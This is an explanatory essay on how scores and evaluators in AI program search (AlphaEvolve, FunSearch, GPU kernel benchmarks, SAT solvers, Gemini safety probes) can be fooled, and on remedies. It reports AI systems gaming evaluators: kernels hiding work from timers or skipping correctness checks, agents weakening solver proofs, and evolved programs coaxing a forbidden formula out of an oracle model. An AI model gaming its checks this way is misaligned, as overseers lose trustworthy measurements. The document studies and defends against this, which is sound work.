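$$p(x) = b_0(1-u)^d + d\,b_1\,u(1-u)^{d-1} + \dots + \binom{d}{k} b_k\,u^k(1-u)^{d-k} + \dots + b_d\,u^d.$$

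Everything on the right except the coefficients b₀, …, b_d is always non-negative, so if none of these coefficients is negative, p can't be negative anywhere on the interval. If any coefficient is negative, the test is inconclusive, and the program halves the interval and tries again.

For example, (x − 0.35)² + 0.001 is positive everywhere, but its Bernstein coefficients on the interval from 0 to 1 are 0.1235, −0.2265 and 0.4235. Because one of them is negative, the test is inconclusive. Repeated halving divides the interval into five smaller ones, and the test succeeds on each. Chen and Gu's proof needed 20 intervals and used exact fractions throughout.

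### Finding the last sign change

Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator with a more reliable one on a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, which describe functions as mixtures of waves. The problem concerns functions f that are symmetric about zero, where both f and its Fourier transform are negative at zero. A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The product of A(f) and the corresponding distance for the Fourier transform can't be arbitrarily small, and the goal is to find how small it can be.

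AlphaEvolve searched among functions that equal their own Fourier transforms and have the form

$$f(x) = p(y)\,e^{-y/2}, \qquad y = 2\pi x^2,$$

where p is a polynomial. The exponential is always positive, so f changes sign exactly where p does. If the last sign change is at y, the product of the two distances is y/(2π). The evaluator therefore has to find the last sign change of a polynomial, without missing one further out.

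In one version of the search, AlphaEvolve chose the positions of double roots, where p touches zero without crossing it. A small rounding error can make p cross zero there. For example, the polynomial (y − 50)² = y² − 100y + 2500 is never negative, but if rounding reduces 2500 to 2499.9999, it becomes negative between 49.99 and 50.01. An evaluator that samples every 0.1 could easily miss that interval and report a bound of about 0.33 from an earlier sign change. The true value for such a function would be 50.01/(2π), or about 8.

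The fast evaluator used floating-point arithmetic, and Georgiev and colleagues describe it as less accurate and leaky. The reliable one used rational arithmetic and was slower, but they don't say by how much, or how often the two disagreed. With exact coefficients, a program can use Sturm's theorem to count a polynomial's roots in any interval without sampling. Chen and Gu used it as a second check on their own polynomials.

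As the number of double roots in the search rose from six to ten, the bound fell from 0.32831 to 0.32784. With eleven it fell to 0.324228, much more than all the earlier drops combined. Such a jump is worth rechecking with the slow evaluator, and Georgiev and colleagues don't say which evaluator produced which bound. The values could still be correct, because other mathematicians have announced a bound of 0.3102.

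In a simpler version of the search, with only three coefficients to choose, *The FM Agent* (2025) improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.3520991044225 to 0.3520991044161. An evaluator has to locate the sign change to about eleven decimal places to tell which result is better.

### Sofas that pass through walls

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. The shape may slide and rotate but can't leave the floor. Joseph Gerver designed a sofa with an area of about 2.2195 in 1992, and Baek (2024) proved in *Optimality of Gerver's Sofa* that no larger one exists. Georgiev and colleagues also studied a three-dimensional version, in which a solid object has to pass two corners, one turning sideways and the other upwards.

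AlphaEvolve proposed a path, given as a list of positions and rotations, rather than the sofa's shape. The evaluator moved a large block of material along this path, removed every part that left the corridor, and took what remained as the sofa.

If the evaluator checked only the listed positions, a path that listed very few of them would score best. In three dimensions, the 4 × 1 × 1 block fits entirely inside the corridor at both the start and the end. A path listing only those two positions would keep the whole block and score 4, even though the block would have to pass through the walls to get from one to the other. Tao compares this kind of error to "clipping", the video-game term for objects passing through each other. To prevent it, the team's evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times.

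*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Yuzhe Tang, 2026) describes how the three-dimensional evaluator splits the path into steps of at most 0.005 in distance and 0.05° in each angle. The evaluator then replaces each step with four simpler movements: a slide along each of the three axes, followed by a rotation.

The evaluator only needs to check a slide at its start and end, because any line parallel to an axis meets this corridor in a single unbroken stretch. A point that is inside at both ends is therefore inside throughout. During a rotation, a point travels along an arc. The evaluator encloses the arc in a box and checks the box's eight corners. Tang proves that a box lies entirely inside this corridor if all its corners do. Finitely many checks therefore cover the point's whole path.

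The evaluator estimates the sofa's volume by tracking a grid of points. It counts a small cube if its eight corners and the surrounding layer of grid points, 64 points in all, stay inside the corridor throughout the motion. Tang points out that nobody has proved this rule. Near the corridor's inner edges, part of a rotated cube could stick out between the tracked points. Georgiev and colleagues call the resulting volume a rigorous lower bound, but strictly it depends on this unproved rule. The evaluator also doesn't check that the sofa is in one piece, though Tang tested five paths on coarser grids and found a single connected piece every time.

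With the conservative score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of Gerver's sofa when the researchers stopped the experiment. For a sofa that must turn both left and right, it came within 1.5% of the best known shape. In three dimensions, the researchers estimated the volumes of two earlier designs as 1.7391 and 1.7699. AlphaEvolve found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, and the researchers estimated its true volume as 1.84. Tang has since raised the lower bound to 1.8558, again assuming the cube rule. Tang's companion paper, *An upper bound for the three-dimensional moving sofa problem* (2026), proves that no sofa can have a volume greater than about 3.41.

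Tang used conventional numerical optimisation instead of AlphaEvolve and ran into similar exploits. The full evaluator was too slow to run on every candidate, so Tang searched with a simpler one that checked points only at a list of positions along the path. In one early run, the optimiser spread the path's main positions about 30% further apart. The simpler evaluator still filled in intermediate positions using a rule worked out for the original path, so it checked the motion too sparsely. It gave a volume of 1.890, but recalculating the intermediate positions lowered this to 1.841. In later runs, Tang recalculated the intermediate positions regularly and penalised wide spacing.

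One run gained 0.0040 in volume on a grid with spacing 0.01, but only 0.0005 remained when Tang halved the spacing. Tang therefore optimised on the finer grid and rechecked the result on an even finer one. The path that set the new record gained volume on both of these grids but lost 0.0098 on the coarse one, so a search that relied on the coarse grid would have rejected it.

### The cost of worst-case scoring

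Worst-case scoring gives up some real volume to make sure that it doesn't credit any false volume. Tang ran AlphaEvolve's path through the three-dimensional evaluator with several settings:

| Largest step | Grid spacing | Guaranteed volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 1° | 0.002 | 1.7701 |
| 0.005 and 0.05° | 0.005 | 1.7595 |
| 0.005 and 0.05° | 0.002 | 1.8179 |

All three rows describe the same path. Larger steps lower the volume because each point has to clear the corridor throughout a longer, cruder movement. With the coarse settings, AlphaEvolve's sofa would have looked no better than the best earlier design, whose volume was estimated without such deductions.

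Halving the grid spacing from 0.002 to 0.001 increased the time for one of Tang's evaluations from about 27 minutes to about 3.4 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Tang estimates that even the finer grid misses about 0.03 of the record sofa's volume. Halving the spacing again would increase the time to about 30 hours and recover perhaps a third to two thirds of the missing volume.

The deductions can also reject valid candidates. The function (x − 0.35)² + 0.001 is positive everywhere, and the evaluator that uses a limit on the second derivative accepts it with eleven samples. An evaluator that uses only the fact that the slope never exceeds 1.3 has to deduct 1.3h/2 instead, which is 0.065 on the same grid. It therefore rejects the function, and would need roughly 650 samples to accept it. A little mathematical work to find a tighter limit can save a lot of computation.

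Worst-case scoring also makes it safer to let candidates choose how finely the evaluator samples them, because a coarser grid brings larger deductions. Under an ordinary sampled score, a program would benefit from choosing a coarse grid that hid its faults. Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose its own sampling settings worked well in problems about integrals, provided the score allowed for the possible error. One of these problems concerned the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform. AlphaEvolve proposed the correct bell-shaped function either immediately or within two iterations.

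## Speed as a score

The scores in the previous sections describe mathematical objects, and a well-written evaluator can calculate them exactly or at least limit the error. People also use AlphaEvolve and similar systems to make software faster. The score is then the program's running time, a physical measurement that varies from run to run. The evaluator also has to check that the faster program still gives correct answers, and it can usually test only a sample of the possible inputs.

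### AlphaEvolve's faster kernels

Much of this work concerns kernels, programs that perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU) or a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved only the rule that chooses the tile size. The evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs and scored each rule by the kernel's running time. The matrix shapes came from the kernel's users, and the researchers kept half of the shapes out of the search to test the finished rule.

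A bad rule can make this kernel slow, but the kernel still multiplies correctly, because the rule only divides up the work. Different tiles can change the last digits of the result, since they can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. FunSearch's `solve` function similarly keeps cap sets valid even when the evolved function is bad. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel takes up about a twentieth of the training time.

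AlphaEvolve had more freedom with FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention step in large language models. It edited low-level code that a compiler had produced, where a wrong change could alter the results. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. These tests only had to guide the search, because human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

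*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. For one encryption scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. For another, it used a hidden set of fixed inputs and outputs. Within 24 hours, using 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve made the main operation of the first scheme 2.5 times as fast, and two operations of the second 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

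The largest single gain came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers. The values were whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the 16-bit format already in use can hold exactly, so the conversion was unnecessary. Checking all 256 values is enough to confirm this. Other edits are harder to confirm. For instance, correct outputs wouldn't show whether the new code leaks secrets through its running time. A programmer reviews the winning code before it goes into the library.

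In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to train and run models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. The announcement doesn't describe how either company timed the programs or checked their results.

### Lucky timings

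Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally fast programs, and the evaluator times each of them once, with a random error of 2%. The largest of 1,000 independent Gaussian errors is about 3.2 standard deviations on average, so the program with the best time will look about 6.5% faster than it is, and deploying it would bring no speedup.

Timing each program k times and taking the average divides the error by √k:

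| Runs per program | Error of the average | False lead of the best program | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6.5% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1% | 3.2% | 4,000 |
| 25 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 25,000 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.65% | 100,000 |

Averaging shrinks the false lead but never removes it, and the number of runs needed rises quickly. A method that needs fewer runs is to time every program once, pick the winner and then time the winner again. The winner won because of a lucky error in its first timing, but that luck doesn't carry over to new runs, so the error in a fresh measurement averages zero however many programs the search tried. A hundred fresh runs measure the winner's speed to within about 0.4%, bringing the total to 1,100 runs.

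The new timing has to be reported without combining it with the lucky first one. It also can't be used to choose again. If someone retimes the top ten programs once each and reports the best result, that result will again include a false lead of about 3%.

A fresh measurement corrects the reported speed, but it doesn't help the search choose the right program. Suppose one of the 1,000 programs is 3% faster than the others. If the search times each program once, the faster one will rank first only about 5% of the time. If it averages 25 timings of each, the faster one will almost always rank first.

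Real timing errors are often lopsided, because other activity on a machine can slow a program down but rarely speeds it up. That makes the false lead smaller than in this example. Some errors are the same on every run, and averaging can't reduce those. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel search at Amazon whose GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than those of the public benchmark it was competing on. This made its kernels look about 1.19 times as fast as they did on the benchmark's site. The higher clock speed helps every kernel in much the same way, so it has little effect on which one is chosen, but it makes them all look too fast in any comparison with a published time.

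The choice of baseline matters even more. Qu and colleagues' kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code from a standard compiler on Amazon's machines, but only 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline on the official site. The clock accounts for a factor of 1.19 in the gap between these speedups, and the slower baseline accounts for a factor of 2.11.

The final speedup was 4.40 times across 209 problems. This is close to a fresh measurement, because the site timed the kernels on its own GPU at a locked clock speed and the agents never saw an official result. The test wasn't completely blind, since people used the public rankings to decide which problems should get more agents. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits how far such a search can grow.

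### False speeds that repeat

Timing the winner again exposes a lucky measurement, but not a program that makes the timer read too low on every run. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, had a timer that allowed this. A GPU can work through several queues of jobs at once. KernelBench put a start marker and an end marker in the main queue and measured the time between them. If a program put its work in a second queue, the GPU could reach the end marker while that work was still running.

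*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a language model that learned to exploit a timing loophole when its training rewarded fast kernels. The end time could be recorded before every queue had finished. Of 250 generated programs, 82 used the loophole, and the apparent speedup across the whole set was 18-fold. Running those programs a hundred times each would have given the same false result. The fix was to wait for every queue to finish before recording the end time.

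Even among a million equally fast programs, chance would make the best-scoring one look less than 10% faster than it is, but there is no such limit on how fast a program can look if it hides its work from the timer.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times over PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. The median speedup was much smaller, at 1.34 times across all 250 KernelBench tasks and 1.52 times across the 186 that the system counted as successes.

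People outside Sakana AI tested the kernels and couldn't reproduce the claimed speedups. In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to find the cause. The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. This happened in "a small percentage of cases" according to the revised paper, and "in a number of cases" according to the company's statement, as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company then strengthened the evaluation code.

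The company's researchers later examined the benchmark itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. Nearly 90 of the tasks had at least one fault, such as tiny outputs, outputs that hardly depended on the inputs, or an inefficient PyTorch baseline. When the researchers removed those tasks, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times.

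Two of their examples show that a large speedup can be misleading even when the kernel gives the right answer. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which contains only zeros off its diagonal. The PyTorch version fills in all the zeros and multiplies by them. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, it does 1,000 multiplications for each entry of the result when one would be enough. The evolved kernel correctly skipped the zeros and ran 51 times as fast, but most of the speedup came from the poor baseline.

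The other task ends by applying the softmax function, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. In this task each list has only one number, so the result is always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. The evolved kernel hard-codes that result and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source code still contains the loops for the earlier steps, but nothing uses their results, so a compiler can remove the loops. The kernel is a trivial solution to a badly chosen task, much like the constant graphons in the search for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture.

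The new benchmark from Lange and colleagues tests kernels on several sets of inputs and starting values, times them in more than one way, and uses a profiler to record what the hardware does. On its tasks, the evolved kernels were at most 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Some of them, including a kernel for a common normalisation step, overfitted to the input shape used in the search and lost performance on other shapes.

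### Why the timer needs its own process

The case for exact checks was based on the assumption that a candidate program can pass only data to the check. Kernel evaluators often violate it for convenience by loading the candidate into the same process as the reference program, the comparison and the timer, so all four share memory.

Sharing memory can give a candidate the right answer without any computation. If the evaluator runs the reference program first and leaves its output in memory, then when the candidate reserves space for its own output, the system may assign it the same block, with the correct answer still there. A candidate that writes nothing to that block passes the comparison in almost no time. A model could produce such a program by accident, by leaving part of the output unfilled, and the search would reward it for being fast.

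The timer is just as exposed, because code in the same process can replace the function that reads the clock, or save the answer from an untimed practice run and return it during the timed one. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) sorts known exploits into three groups: hiding work in parallel queues, reusing stored results, and tampering with the evaluation environment.

Its own evaluator inserts each kernel into the software that companies use to run language models, then measures the whole model's response time and accuracy. The timing and accuracy programs run in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. Timing the whole model also counts work that a kernel pushes into another queue, because the response can't appear until the work it depends on is finished. But a real improvement to one kernel may barely change the total response time.

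### How often kernels game their benchmarks

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the NVIDIA benchmark that Amazon's search later competed on. It has 235 tasks taken from real AI models. While building it, the researchers ran an AI agent on every task and flagged 589 of its submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluator.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports much higher rates, using a broader definition. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second, more realistic set. In 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations, the visible score improved but performance on the hidden tests didn't. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. This definition counts ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks, so the rates aren't comparable with NVIDIA's.

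The same study found that the share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently help on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it made gaming more common.

Invalid kernels can appear without any search. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two that passed KernelBench's correctness check without doing the required work, although nothing had rewarded the model for speed. The check has a fixed tolerance of 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. If every correct output is smaller than 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. An automatic scan for cheating missed both kernels because it looked for calls to existing libraries, and neither kernel made any. Measuring the error relative to the typical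 size of the outputs would catch a kernel that returns zeros.

Better tests seem to prevent most gaming. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared kernels against a faster and fairer PyTorch baseline and tested them on hidden inputs drawn from four distributions. Across five models, 453 kernels passed the tests and beat the baseline. An audit of their code by two other language models confirmed six cases of gaming, or 1.3%, though it may have missed some.

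Qu and colleagues also report that their search found ways to game the score. They caught these during the run and added new checks before submitting anything. Their kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to review at the rate the agents write them, so checking them depends almost entirely on automatic tests. One of their fastest kernels passed on every input shape but failed on unusually large values, which overflowed its 16-bit numbers. They replaced it with a safer kernel, which cut the speed on that task from 1.62 to about 0.48 times the baseline.

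### Solvers that prove their answers

For some programs, such as satisfiability (SAT) solvers, the evaluator can check every answer exactly even though it can't check the program itself. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. If the solver answers yes, it can supply the values, and a simple program can confirm them. If it answers no, it can supply a proof in a standard format called DRAT, which an independent checker can verify.

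In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used language models to evolve complete SAT solvers, starting from five entries in the 2024 SAT Competition. The main speed score was PAR-2, the competition's standard measure, which averages solving times and counts each unsolved formula as twice the 5,000-second time limit.

Without a check on the answers, guessing would improve a solver's PAR-2 score. Suppose a solver fails on 60 of 400 formulas, and each failure counts as 10,000 seconds. If it instead guesses just before the time limit and half its guesses are right, those 30 formulas count as 5,000 seconds each. The solver's average falls by 375 seconds, even if the evaluator treats every wrong guess as unsolved. A guess comes with no satisfying values and no proof, so checking for this evidence removes the benefit of guessing.

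In an early run of 20 cycles without fixed rules, the agents tried something similar, exploring shortcuts that stopped early and predicted that a formula was satisfiable, and edits that weakened the proofs. Seven of the 20 cycles failed outright and eight produced much slower solvers. At first, the evaluator checked answers only after a full benchmark run, so each faulty solver wasted at least an hour and a half, and the bad results misled later cycles.

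Yu and colleagues then wrote a two-stage verifier by hand. The first stage compiles the solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas. The second runs it on harder formulas with known answers and checks every set of values and every proof the solver returns. Only solvers that pass both stages get a speed score. In the main run of 70 cycles, the system discarded 11 solvers that crashed on some formulas, four that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine that were much slower. No solver that passed both stages later gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

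The researchers tested the evolved solvers on formulas from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas. On the same machines, that year's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

The verifier couldn't guarantee that PAR-2 measured what the researchers wanted. They kept PAR-2 out of the feedback for the first 33 cycles because they feared the agents would find odd optimisations that suited the way the score was calculated. Early on, when the feedback emphasised the number of formulas solved, the solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable ones. After the researchers added PAR-2, which also rewarded correct solvers, the improvement shifted towards satisfiable ones.

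### What each remedy makes exact

No single remedy makes a speed score exact, because the score combines a claim about correctness with a measurement of time.

| Remedy | What it makes exact | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | The comparison and the timer run as their authors wrote them | Whether the tests are thorough, and timing noise |
| Fresh random inputs | The chance of missing a fault of a given frequency | Rare faults |
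| Instruction counts | The cost of a run, if the program always follows the same steps | Whether a lower count means less time |
| Checkable evidence with each answer | The correctness of that answer | Speed |
| Equivalence proof | Correctness on every input | Speed, and whether the task was worth doing |

Random test inputs work best when the evaluator generates them after loading the candidate program, so that the program can't have stored the answers. If a program is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, n independent tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 tests, that probability is less than 1% for a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, but 99.95% for one that is wrong on one input in a million. The calculation applies only to inputs of the kind tested, so the Amazon kernel that failed on large values could have passed any number of tests with ordinary ones.

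Counting instructions avoids the noise in clock times, because a program that follows the same steps should give the same count on every run. But instructions take different amounts of time, and a program with fewer of them can be slower if it waits longer for data from memory. A search that rewards low counts therefore needs a final timing test.

Hardware counters can also show whether a kernel did the work. Two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers take up about 67 million bytes in total. If the counters record only one million bytes fetched from main memory, the kernel can't have read both matrices unless they were already in the chip's cache. Lin and colleagues rule that out by clearing the cache between runs. They also lock the clock speed so that timings are comparable.

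They also calculate a minimum possible time for each task from the amount of arithmetic and data it involves and the limits of the hardware. If $t_b$ is the baseline's time, $t_{\min}$ the minimum and $t$ the kernel's time, the score is

$$\frac{t_b-t_{\min}}{(t-t_{\min})+(t_b-t_{\min})}.$$

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a minimum of 20, a kernel that takes 40 microseconds scores 80/100 = 0.8. A reported time of 10 microseconds would give 80/70, or about 1.14. Any score above 1 means the timing is wrong, the kernel skipped some work, or the minimum is wrong. Similarly, a cap set of 113 points in dimension 6 would indicate a fault in the evaluator. This check can't catch a false time that stays above the minimum.

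Equivalence proofs would settle correctness, but they are rarely available. Gorantala and colleagues say that automatically checking whether evolved code is equivalent to the original is an unsolved research problem in their setting. Checking equivalence is easier when there are few possible inputs. A circuit that takes two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 input combinations, and a computer can test them all. Google accepted AlphaEvolve's rewrite of a TPU arithmetic circuit, which removed unnecessary bits, only after it passed verification of its function.

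Floating-point arithmetic makes equivalence itself harder to define. In ordinary double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Many legitimate speedups reorder sums, so requiring identical digits would rule them out. A proof must instead show that the difference stays within a limit that someone has to choose.

Even a perfect equivalence proof would not rule out the kernel that replaced a softmax with the constant 1, because the kernel gives the right answer for every input. Only a better choice of task can prevent this. Lin and colleagues ran their agent on every proposed task before release and removed those where it could get large speedups by exploiting the problem's wording.

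## Scores that stand in for the real goal

People want a shorter running time for its own sake. Many other scores are proxies, which matter only because they tend to rise along with something that nobody can compute directly. Even when the evaluator calculates a proxy perfectly and every candidate obeys the rules, the best-scoring program can still fail to do what the people who set up the search wanted.

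### Rules tested on samples

In FunSearch's bin-packing experiments, the number of bins used on sample problems stood in for performance on future items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started the search from best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. They trained on randomly generated problems and tested the result on four standard sets, OR1 to OR4, which contain increasing numbers of items. The training problems were the same size as those in OR1. This table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum (first fit puts each item in the first bin with room).

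| Rule | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 6.45% | 5.74% | 5.23% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |

FunSearch's advantage over best fit is smallest on problems of the size it trained on and largest on OR4, where it uses half as many extra bins. A rule that had only adapted to the training problems would probably show the opposite pattern. The researchers evolved separate rules for items with a different distribution of sizes, which resembles that of many real scheduling problems. On problems with 100,000 of those items, FunSearch used 0.03% extra bins and best fit used 3.79%.

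One of the rules for the OR problems gives each bin a priority of 1000 − b(b − s), where b is the space left in the bin and s is the size of the item. For the fullest bin with room, the rule then multiplies the priority by s and subtracts (b − s)⁴. If the item has size 40 and two bins have 42 and 70 left, the fuller bin gets (1000 − 84) × 40 − 16 = 36,624 and the other gets −1,100, so the item goes into the fuller bin and leaves a gap of 2. If the fuller bin has 60 left instead, its priority is −168,000, and the item goes into the other bin. That leaves a gap of 30 where best fit would have left 20, but later items are more likely to fill the larger gap.

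Dividing every size by 100 doesn't change the packing problem, but it changes what this rule does. The item now has size 0.4, and the bins have 0.42 and 0.7 left. The fuller bin scores about 400 and the other about 999.8, so the rule chooses the emptier bin over an almost perfect fit. Multiplying by s raises the fullest bin's score when s is above 1 and lowers it when s is below 1. No number of further tests in the original units would reveal this.

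AlphaEvolve tackled a version of bin packing in Google's data centres, where the bins are machines and the items are jobs that need both processors and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, which strands its remaining processors. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve the function that ranks machines for each new job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory, the evolved function gives the machine a score of

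$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c = m. The function therefore gives higher scores to machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores −4.875. Putting the job on the second machine would leave 2 processors and 56 GB, and much of that memory could be stranded.

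The evaluator ran each function in a simulator on past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best function on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, installed it across Google's data centres and measured the effect. The function recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A bad function could have wasted resources, but it couldn't have sent a job to a machine without room, because Google's scheduling software selects the eligible machines before the function ranks them.

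The 0.7% figure is the best evidence here because it was measured after installation. The unseen workloads ran in the same simulator as the training workloads, so a fault in the simulator could have inflated both scores. Even the 0.7% figure doesn't cover some possible effects, such as whether certain kinds of job now wait longer.

### What a held-out test can catch

The tests on OR1 to OR4 and on recent workloads are held-out tests, which score a finished program on cases that the search never used. They address the error that comes from scoring programs on unrepresentative problems. Repeating the measurement can't fix this error as it can the random error in timing a program, because a packing rule uses the same number of bins every time it runs on the same problems.

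If each test case gives a score between 0 and 1, and n cases come independently from the same source as future cases, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average on the test differs from the true average by t or more with probability at most

$$2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 1,000 cases, the test average is within 0.043 of the true average at least 95% of the time. The number of programs the search tried doesn't affect this margin, because the search never used these cases to choose among them. If people test 100 finished programs and pick the best, the margin grows to 0.064. If they feed test results back into the search, the guarantee no longer applies, because the test cases have become training cases.

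The guarantee also depends on the test cases resembling future ones. AlphaEvolve's tiling programs for the Olympiad problem would have passed a held-out test of new perfect squares but failed one that included other sizes. A held-out test also cannot reveal that the score leaves out something people care about.

Held-out tests catch a lot of false progress. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Some of the tasks were programming-contest problems with public tests, which the search used, and private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

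### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into several of these difficulties when it used AlphaEvolve in its own safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to detect people trying to use Gemini for cyberattacks, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Probes add little computation because the model already computes that activity. The real goal is to catch attackers without blocking ordinary users, and the score was a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms on sets of example prompts.

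AlphaEvolve started from an existing design called an attention probe and produced about 2,500 new ones. It closed roughly half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe. The researchers tested one design from early in the run and one from the end, along with a probe they designed themselves.

| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
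|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% | 1.11% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 1.72% |
| Designed by people | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% |

The score that AlphaEvolve optimised left out long ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Both evolved probes did worse than the attention probe on both kinds of prompt, though their overall test error was lower. Some of this may be chance, since each result comes from a single trained probe with its own threshold for raising an alarm. The final design also did better on another set of disguised attacks, missing 28% of them while the attention probe missed 43%. Still, the jailbreak results are a good reason to track measures outside the score, as Kramár and colleagues recommend.

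The held-out measures also improved less than the optimised ones. A probe's training starts from random numbers, so the same design can perform better or worse depending on the "seed" that generates them. Kramár and colleagues think a large early drop in AlphaEvolve's error came from selecting lucky seeds. They reduced the problem by training each design with several seeds and combining the results. They also simulated a simplified version of the search, with assumed amounts of real improvement and noise, to judge whether more precise measurements were worthwhile.

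To compare designs fairly, the researchers trained each one with 100 seeds, kept the probe with the lowest validation error, and estimated how often one design would beat another under this procedure. AlphaEvolve's final design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time and the human-designed probe almost exactly half the time.

Gideoni and colleagues found the same kind of noise in searches for programs that answer maths-competition questions by calling a language model several times. The selected programs' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the questions used in the search and a later year's questions. The later questions may have been harder, but a majority vote among several answers lost only about 5%. Measuring accuracy to within a standard deviation of 0.5% would take more than 60 attempts per question, at over 20 times the usual cost. It is cheaper to score every program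 roughly and measure only the top fifth more carefully. With this change and a more robust way of comparing programs, random sampling found a program about as good as a majority vote among ten answers.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to write disguised attack prompts for testing the probes, and found another fault. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the server running the language model, and the evaluator counted a missing reply as a successful attack. More seeds would not have fixed this. The researchers changed the evaluator to count a missing reply as a failed attack.

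### A language model inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues tried two games in which AlphaEvolve's programs could communicate with language models while the evaluator was scoring them. In the first game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for each correct guess, lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and lost 10 units each time it asked a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions, which took hundreds of model calls, so they could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle.

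Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs worded their questions in a way that sometimes made the oracle reveal the formula, although its instructions forbade this. From then on, the highest-scoring programs were those that got the formula out of the oracle fastest.

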